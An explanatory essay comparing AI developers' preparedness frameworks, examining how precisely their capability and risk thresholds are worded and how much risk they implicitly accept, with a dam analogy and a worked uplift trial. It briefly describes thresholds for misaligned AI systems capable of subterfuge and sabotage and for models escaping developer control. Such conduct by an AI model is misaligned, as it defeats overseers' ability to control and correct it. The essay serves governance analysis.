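# How specific are AI companies' risk thresholds, and how much risk do they accept?

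## What is a preparedness framework, and what is risk appetite?

A preparedness framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find, measure and limit the most severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In each document, the developer describes in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to protections once a model has them.

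Risk appetite, an older idea from general risk management, is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Banks and airlines have one, and so do AI companies, even if they haven't written it down. An outsider would expect to find an AI company's risk appetite in its preparedness framework.

### The conditional promise

A framework centres on an if-then rule. If a model can do X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place, and if the developer cannot put Y in place, it will stop. X might be the ability to guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known pathogen. Y might combine filters that block such requests, monitoring of users, and security tight enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The developer checks whether a model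 can do X by running evaluations, which test what the model can do at its best.

The rule is conditional because nobody knows when a model will acquire a given ability. A developer can keep building as long as the model lacks that ability, and it decides how to respond before it has a finished product it would like to sell. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, decisions about safeguards may become ad hoc if thresholds aren't set in advance. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so this is the developers' own argument for committing themselves early.

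OpenAI's version has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that the model therefore required stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote that threshold, ran evaluations against it and judged that Astra met it.

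Some frameworks lack parts of the rule. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found safeguards on release in all twelve, thresholds of the form "if a model can do X" in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

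METR says it introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that those three companies already had detailed policies when sixteen developers made a joint pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced the pledge on 21 May in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

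In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company would explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models were to the thresholds. It would develop and deploy a model further only if it judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below them. "In the extreme", if no safeguard could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

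That is a strong promise, but the signatories may define a threshold in many ways, including by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, or the setting in which people use the model. Whichever they choose, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". No company had to name a probability. At the summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

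Four more companies have signed since, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025. Most of the twelve frameworks were recent, since the number of companies with one more than doubled that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review backed by some thirty governments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It lists the remaining two separately, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting Samsung's framework would bring the twelve to thirteen.

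The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, regularly grades AI developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that two of the missing companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework some sixteen months after the deadline they had accepted. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two other leading Chinese developers, had not signed.

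### Risk, thresholds and a dam

In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean a danger, how likely it is, or how bad it would be. A definition used to set limits has to combine probability and severity over a stated period.

In a made-up example, a company runs a dam above a town, and a collapse would kill a thousand people. Engineers put the chance of collapse at one in 10,000 a year. The time period matters because the chance over a fifty-year life is much higher, about one in 200. The estimate also has to include the number of deaths, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a collapse would be a catastrophe or would only flood a field.

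A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself. For the dam, it might be that the yearly chance of a collapse killing a thousand people must stay below one in 100,000, a limit this dam exceeds. Aviation regulators set thresholds like this, and the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Regulators can do so because they have long records of flights and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, while AI developers have no comparable records or understanding of their own systems.

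A capability threshold describes a dangerous task that a model can perform or help with. It is like a mark on a dam wall above which a breach would reach the town. Anyone can check whether the water is above the mark, but that doesn't establish how likely the wall is to give way. Capability thresholds have become the most common kind in company frameworks. The Forum defends them as a compromise because they are easier to measure than the probability of disaster and track danger better than compute thresholds, which are limits on the amount of calculation used in training. It concedes that a capability threshold alone may not account for how people will use a system after release.

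Many companies express these capabilities as uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a baseline such as a search engine. The tasks of concern are those that could lead to severe harm, which each company defines for itself in terms of deaths, financial losses or only qualitative descriptions.

Once the water passes the mark, the dam's owner must meet a safeguard standard, such as having a spillway able to carry a flood of a given size and a siren that is tested every month. For a model, the standard might be filters that withstand a stated amount of expert effort to bypass them. The residual risk is the chance of disaster that remains with the safeguards in place, allowing for faults such as blocked grates in the spillway. If the owner has to persuade an inspector that this risk is low enough, it submits a safety case, which is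 a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The signatories of the Seoul text promised to keep residual risk below their thresholds, but most of the published frameworks set thresholds for capabilities. Residual risk is a probability of harm, so it cannot be compared directly with a capability threshold. Safeguards can lower that probability while leaving the capability unchanged. To keep the promise, a company with only a capability threshold must also judge that its safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and for that it needs some idea of what level is acceptable.

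Marginal risk is the amount of risk that something adds to what was already there. Suppose a badly kept older dam above the same town has a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year. A new dam with a one in 10,000 chance raises the town's risk by only a tenth, as its owner can truthfully say. But if ten new owners each build a dam on that reasoning, the town's risk doubles.

AI companies openly reason this way. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a model creates heightened marginal risk when it is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its listed catastrophic scenarios. This is reasonable, since withholding a model protects nobody if the same help is freely available elsewhere. But it becomes a problem when the baseline includes competitors'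 latest models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that standards across the industry could weaken together as a result.

### Appetite and tolerance

ISO Guide 73, the risk management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or keep. It defines risk tolerance as the organisation's readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment in order to achieve its objectives. Both definitions describe an attitude to risk, and neither requires the organisation to express it as a number.

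People who write about AI often use "tolerance" more strictly. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI define it as the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Other writers treat "appetite" and "tolerance" as synonyms, but it helps to use "appetite" for the general stance and "tolerance" for the measurable limit that puts it into practice. The dam company's appetite might be "we accept a small risk of flooding in return for cheap electricity, but no added risk from skipping repairs". Its tolerance would be the one in 100,000 chance per year. A risk threshold is then a tolerance written down for a particular harm.

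A company first decides how likely a given harm can be before the risk is unacceptable. It then works out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit without safeguards, and these become its capability thresholds. Finally, it works out how good the safeguards must be to bring the residual risk back under the limit. Stelling and colleagues want companies to support each pairing of threshold and safeguard with a model of how the harm would happen, and to leave a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly.

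In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend much the same sequence. Their sample risk threshold limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. This is a limit on marginal risk, and it would still need a time period. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

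A company that does none of this has still accepted some level of risk. If the dam's owner builds a spillway for the flood that comes once in a hundred years, it has accepted about a one per cent chance each year of a flood too big for the spillway, even if it never states that figure. Likewise, a developer that releases a model with a given set of filters and a given level of security has accepted whatever chance of severe harm remains, on behalf of many other people. A developer that judges this risk negligible has still set a level, without putting a figure on it.

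Stelling and colleagues write that a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes the tolerance harder for outsiders to examine. Outsiders can infer from a release that the company preferred releasing to waiting, given what it believed. They cannot infer whether it accepted a risk of one in a million or one in a hundred, and the people who approved the release may not know either.

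### What "voluntary" means

The Seoul signatories called their commitments voluntary. For most of the frameworks' short history, this has meant that each company writes its own framework, decides what it means (including whether a model has crossed a threshold), and can change it. At Seoul, the companies said their approaches might evolve and promised to publish their reasons for any changes.

Companies do revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Revision can be reasonable, since models have improved quickly and people knew little in 2023 about how to test them. But some changes weaken the companies' commitments. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models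 approached a danger line. Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

Companies are still making voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* as a set of voluntary commitments. But preparedness frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary, because some laws now refer to them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers includes requirements for frameworks, and California makes large developers publish one and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers covered by the California law still write the rules they can be fined for breaking, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains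 legally unclear what would count as a violation.

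## How specific are the published thresholds?

If a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own framework, outsiders need to be able to tell when the company has broken it. For a capability threshold, they need to know six things: who is using the model (the actor), what the actor is trying to do (the task), what the actor could do without the model (the baseline), how much difference the model has to make (the size of effect), which results determine whether the model has reached the threshold (the evidence), and what the company must then do (the required response).

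A made-up threshold with all six might read: "An outside laboratory will run a trial with 200 biology undergraduates. If those using our model complete a set of laboratory exercises with a harmless virus at least twice as often as those using a search engine, we will not release the model until expert testers have spent 1,000 hours failing to get past its filters." Two biologists could object to every figure here and still agree, from the trial's results, on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

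Some thresholds need fewer parts. If a model acts alone, the threshold doesn't need to name an actor, because the actor is the model. A threshold also doesn't need to state a baseline if no software could do the task before, because the baseline is then zero.

### Weapons and the word "meaningful"

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry specifies the actor, the task and the baseline, but not the size of the effect. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help the novice would not otherwise have had, but OpenAI doesn't define how much of it counts as "meaningful". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model with unlimited access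 to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. That doubles the chance, which sounds meaningful, but it adds only one success per 10,000 attempts, which may not. The rest of the wording doesn't settle whether the model crosses the threshold, because "assistance" comes in degrees, while "enables" suggests that a novice who would have failed now succeeds. Two readers could reasonably disagree about whether this model is above the threshold.

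The date in the baseline matters more than it may seem to. If OpenAI compared each model with the best tools of the day, a long run of small improvements could carry novices all the way to a weapon without any single model counting as meaningful help. A baseline fixed at 2021 prevents that. OpenAI gives the same year as an example when it explains which harms it tracks at all, namely those that people could not already cause with existing tools. (It separately keeps the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.)

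This baseline was new in version 2. The equivalent threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered "meaningfully improved assistance" that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI mentioned textbooks and search engines as a comparison only when describing its lowest level of risk.

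Version 2 is more specific but also narrower. In 2023, a model reached High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat, and Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known one. Under version 2, an expert's novel threat counts only if it is "highly dangerous". A model that helped anyone create a known threat would now reach only High. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research, which have no High or Critical thresholds.

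Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The first threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and deploy them. Anthropic describes the actor about as clearly as OpenAI does, and the task it describes is longer because it includes deploying the weapon. But Anthropic states no baseline for this threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether the help has to be significant compared with a search engine or with a rival's chatbot.

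Anthropic is much more exact about novel weapons. Its threshold concerns a well-resourced team trying to design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic's example, in a footnote, is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, where the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds). A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for that specialist.

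This wording gives no percentage or multiple for the size of the effect, but it leaves less room for argument than "meaningful" because people have a fair idea of what it means to do a specialist's job. Anthropic has to judge from indirect signs whether a model meets the threshold, since nobody can give a team millions of dollars and ask it to build the weapon. The wording is recent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists this threshold and the one for automated AI research as updated since the previous report.

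Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers didn't intend, is the loosest of the four. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. It must also be plausible that sabotage by such a system could make a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. Nearly every term in this threshold is a matter of degree. The threshold also depends partly on how people use a model, which a company can change quickly without retraining the model.

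### Breaking into "many" systems

Thresholds for cyberattacks can be simpler, because a model may carry out the whole attack itself. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

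The 2023 version required a model to find such flaws "across all software projects". No tester could show that a model can break all software, so a company could have read this as a threshold that no model would demonstrably reach. The newer threshold is lower and easier to test, but its "many" could mean ten systems or a thousand, and OpenAI doesn't list the systems that count. OpenAI's explanation of the risk beside the new threshold still refers to exploits for "all software", apparently a leftover from the old text.

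The High level for cybersecurity depends on similar words. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations, such as by automating attacks end to end against "reasonably hardened" targets. In 2023, OpenAI did attach a number to this kind of help. A model reached the Medium level if it raised attackers' productivity past a threshold, and OpenAI's example was ">2x time saved", meaning it saved them more than half their time. But OpenAI could still release models at Medium, so reaching that level required nothing of the company. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in Version 2, saying they had played no part in how the framework operated.

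These texts may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, described new monitoring and security measures at length but gave no new capability thresholds. In it, OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI used the existing framework to place its Astra model at the Critical level, although it had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

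On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework since then.

### Thresholds with numbers in them

The most precise thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it causes a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and if that pace can continue for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

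This threshold is much more specific than "meaningful assistance". It gives a dated baseline, a ratio and a duration, so an outsider could roughly check it against a list of OpenAI's models and their release dates. But OpenAI doesn't explain how to decide whether a new improvement is equivalent to the step from o1 to o3, and model generations have no standard size. It also doesn't explain why the threshold is five times the old pace instead of three, though it does say why rapid acceleration would be dangerous (its oversight might not keep up).

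If "several months" means three, a model would also have driven about three generations of progress before anyone could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which would give earlier warning but has no number. The High level for self-improvement has no number either. It requires the model's impact to equal that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

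Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two criteria, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is met if AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects double the normal rate of progress and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The normal rate is both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has sustained, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.

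Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to give 81, so doubling the rate raises the yearly figure from 9 to 81, not 18.

On that scale, a fivefold rate like OpenAI's would mean a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, in a year. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI counts model generations instead of effective scaleup. Still, a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and far short of OpenAI's. Anthropic's threshold can also take effect earlier, because an expected doubling is enough. However, an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than an observation, and Anthropic names no single index for measuring progress in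 "aggregate capabilities".

Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model passes whenever something else offers the same help. xAI sets a numerical limit on how often its model may answer restricted questions. Anyone with the list of questions could check whether the model stays within that limit, but the limit measures how well a safeguard works, not how much harm the answers could do.

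A limit on how often a model answers restricted questions doesn't cap the chance that a determined person gets an answer. If a model answers one restricted question in 100, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban a user long before the hundredth. But estimating the risk of harm from an answer rate still requires assumptions about who is asking, how often, and what they could do with a reply.

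### Who decides, and what follows

Even when a threshold is well worded, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a given level. It doesn't include those scores in the framework. It can follow up with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. The final determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

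In 2023, OpenAI planned to put its evidence in a public scorecard. One test in the template was whether undergraduates with some biology coursework write better instructions for developing a dangerous agent with the model and a search engine than with a search engine alone. This is similar to the made-up trial above, with an actor, a task and a baseline. But OpenAI marked the whole template as illustrative, filled in the results as "X% vs Y%", and described its thresholds at the time as speculative.

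Companies have decent reasons to leave room for judgement in their thresholds. A test can become too easy within months, and a model might pass it without being dangerous, or fail it because the testers did not draw out its full ability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, a cautious rule that would be hard to combine with a fixed pass mark. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed its thresholds, or on which protections will be enough. Instead, it requires a strong argument for safety each time. It concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like independent bodies to judge the arguments.

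The required responses range from strict to open-ended. OpenAI's clearest commitment is at the Critical level, where it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The required action is clear, but OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt. At the High level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do.

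The 2023 version had a firmer test for release because it specified which results would block one. OpenAI would run the same evaluations on the model with its protections in place, and could release the model only if the result was Medium or lower. A weakness of this test was that filters might lower the evaluation result more easily than they would stop a patient attacker.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits version 2 with a more sensible structure and clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. It objects that the sections on safeguards mostly omit the level of assurance OpenAI requires, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is fair for the High level. At the Critical level, the framework does commit OpenAI to halt, although OpenAI controls the way out of that commitment.

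Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as robust as its existing ones, including classifiers (automated filters) no weaker than its first generation. For AI research, its plans include logging all critical development work and building an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme do, which could be checked by counting.

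The more demanding column is a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic misuse will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot follow this recommendation unconditionally on its own. Earlier versions were stricter. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

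The table compares the main thresholds on each of the six parts. Words in quotation marks are the companies' own, and the thresholds don't define them further.

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Baseline | Size of effect | Evidence | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023, High, weapons | People with basic training | Create a threat | None stated at this level | "Meaningfully improved" help | Scorecard, results left blank | No release until score falls to Medium |
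| OpenAI 2025, High, weapons | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help | Tests, then judgement | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI 2025, Critical, cyber | The model alone | Find and exploit unknown flaws | None needed | "Many" critical systems | Tests, then judgement | Halt until Critical safeguards are specified |
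| OpenAI 2025, Critical, AI research | The model | Cause a generational improvement | Pace of 2024 | Five times as fast for "several months" | The pace, once observed | Halt until Critical safeguards are specified |
| Anthropic 2026, known weapons | People with, for example, science degrees | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None stated | "Significantly help" | Not fixed in advance | Keep or improve current protections |
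| Anthropic 2026, novel weapons | Well-funded team of recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon | Best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Not fixed in advance | Extend protections to more uses |
| Anthropic 2026, AI research (acceleration route) | The model | Speed up AI progress | Expected rate and fastest sustained rate without AI help | Twice as fast | Observed or expected progress | Security projects, logging, testing, outside review |

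The companies are most specific about actors and tasks and least specific about evidence. They give numbers for the size of effect only in AI research, where a developer can measure its own speed. Measuring how much a model helps would-be attackers is harder, because the developer would need to know how well the attackers would have done without it.

### Fifty deaths or thousands

A limit on risk must also specify a size of harm, and OpenAI has published two. Under its Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version used the vaguer phrase "many individuals" instead of "thousands of people". The harms in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to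 $1 billion of property damage or losses.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the two death tolls differ by a factor of at least 40, and the financial figures differ by at least 200. A company can sensibly have separate policies for disasters and catastrophes, and these two documents have different purposes. OpenAI wrote the newer one to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

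More oddly, the capability descriptions hardly change between the two frameworks. The governance framework sorts models into three tiers. Its third tier for cyberattacks repeats OpenAI's Critical threshold, including the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems", and its second tier for weapons repeats the High threshold, including the word "meaningful" and the 2021 baseline. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from a limit on the probability of harm, some of them would probably have changed when the harm shrank by a factor of 40, because an attack that causes $1 billion in damage presumably takes less skill than one that causes $200 billion.

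For biological weapons, the same threshold might reasonably cover harm to fifty people and harm to fifty thousand, because a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen poses both risks. This explanation is less plausible for cyberattacks. OpenAI probably started with a description of worrying abilities and added the legal definition of harm afterwards.

OpenAI's governance framework comes close to stating a risk tolerance. OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. It then decides whether the remaining risk falls within "acceptable levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins". If the risk is too high, it will not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The passage gives no numerical limit, so readers cannot tell how much risk OpenAI would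 accept.

OpenAI gives one concrete example of a safety margin. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold. But the margin applies to the measurement of capability, and it would work the same way whether OpenAI accepted a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million. OpenAI has no tiers yet for manipulation of people and elections, and calls its approach to them exploratory.

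Anthropic's versions of the phrase have been no more exact. In the second generation of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to reduce interim risk to "acceptable levels" if it could not immediately apply the safeguards a model required. In the current version, it aims to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". It defines catastrophic risk by examples, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, without giving a number of deaths or a dollar amount. Its novel-weapons threshold, which includes a comparison to COVID-19, comes closest to giving a scale.

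### How the twelve frameworks score

The pattern extends well beyond two companies. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, against 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. They published a percentage score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations, their reasoning, and suggestions for improvement.

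Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying commitments their competitors have already made.

Copying would help least with risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance and the thresholds that put it into practice. The imaginary company would score only 39 per cent in this area, the lowest of the four, compared with 75 per cent in governance. Companies can borrow committees and audits from banks, but there is no comparable set of methods for estimating the risk from a new AI model.

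Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, which they take to mean giving both a probability and a severity. They found that companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition, in either numbers or words. A company could therefore earn some credit without giving a probability. A precise verbal description, like Anthropic's specialist, would have been an improvement on many of the texts.

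xAI's answer-rate limit did not lift it to 25 per cent on this measure either. In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, such a limit fits best as a "key control indicator", a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. They want each of these paired with a "key risk indicator", such as a score on a test of dangerous ability, and both tied to the company's tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, a reader cannot tell whether an answer rate of one in 100 is strict or lax.

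Stelling and colleagues rated what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They acknowledge that they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their criteria come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also helped to write the assessment, so a low score partly means that a company has not organised its policy the way SaferAI recommends. Stelling and colleagues also say that low scores may be natural for such a young field when it is compared with industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

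Some of the results are also out of date. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent predates version 3 of its policy, which removed the unilateral commitment to pause and introduced regular public risk reports. Those changes would probably push its score in opposite directions. The assessment also predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, though its unspecified "acceptable levels" would hardly have raised OpenAI's score for risk tolerance.

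The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is more current, with evidence recent enough to cover both documents. But it grades companies on their safety practices as a whole, and frameworks are only one part of those. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe had 33 indicators across six domains, while they used 65 criteria for frameworks alone. A company with vague thresholds could still earn a respectable grade through its research or openness, so the index is a better guide to a company's general conduct than to the wording of its commitments.

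## Why does a vague threshold weaken a commitment?

The wording of a company's policy matters because other people rely on it, even though a company with a badly worded policy may still behave well. Governments deciding whether to legislate, rivals deciding how cautious they can be, and employees deciding whether to object to a release all depend partly on what the company has promised, and a vague promise is less useful to them.

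### Predicting and checking

Outsiders cannot plan around a promise if they cannot tell when it will apply. In 2023, Anthropic planned to apply its own safeguards when a model reached a threshold, and hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. In February 2026, it reported that this had mostly not worked, because the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

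The threshold for AI research caused a different problem. In February 2026, Anthropic described it as fitting two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double progress. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the overall rate. In July, it revised the threshold again to address the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace stays flat because other sources of progress have slowed. A model in that case would not cross the threshold. Anyone who used the February wording to predict Anthropic's response could have been wrong twice within five months, even if everyone at Anthropic acted in good faith.

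Vague wording also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its promise. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and had not designed the tests in one area around the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It could report them because the policy specified the number of months and the size of the margin. A threshold such as "meaningful" help from a model gives no definite point from which to measure a delay.

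Some of the missing detail exists but isn't public. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for weapons, but that it kept a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It considered the list sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. This is a sensible way to handle dangerous details. Anyone who has the list can check the company's conduct against it, but the public has to trust those few readers to do so.

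### One trial, two honest readings

Suppose a developer randomly splits 100 novices into two groups of 50. Both groups have a search engine, and one also has the model. Everyone attempts the same harmless laboratory task. Five people succeed without the model (10 per cent) and nine succeed with it (18 per cent). The model has raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, or multiplied it by 1.8.

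With so few people, luck could account for much of that difference. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between repeated trials, is √(0.10 × 0.90/50 + 0.18 × 0.82/50), or about 6.9 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly −5.5 to +21.5 points, so the model could have slightly hindered people or tripled their chances.

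Two honest readers can understand these results correctly and still disagree about whether the model provides meaningful uplift, because they disagree about what "meaningful" requires. One concludes that it doesn't, since the interval includes zero and 41 of the 50 people who had the model still failed. The other concludes that it does, since the best estimate is that the model nearly doubles the success rate, which would mean about 80 more successes for every thousand people who tried the task.

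More specific wording would settle whether the model has crossed the threshold, but the answer depends on the wording chosen. The model has crossed if the threshold is an increase of at least 5 percentage points on the best estimate, but not if it is a doubling of the success rate. The company must also say how it will treat uncertain evidence. This model is below the threshold if the rule requires the whole interval to be above zero, but above it if the rule counts a model as crossing unless the whole interval is below 5 points.

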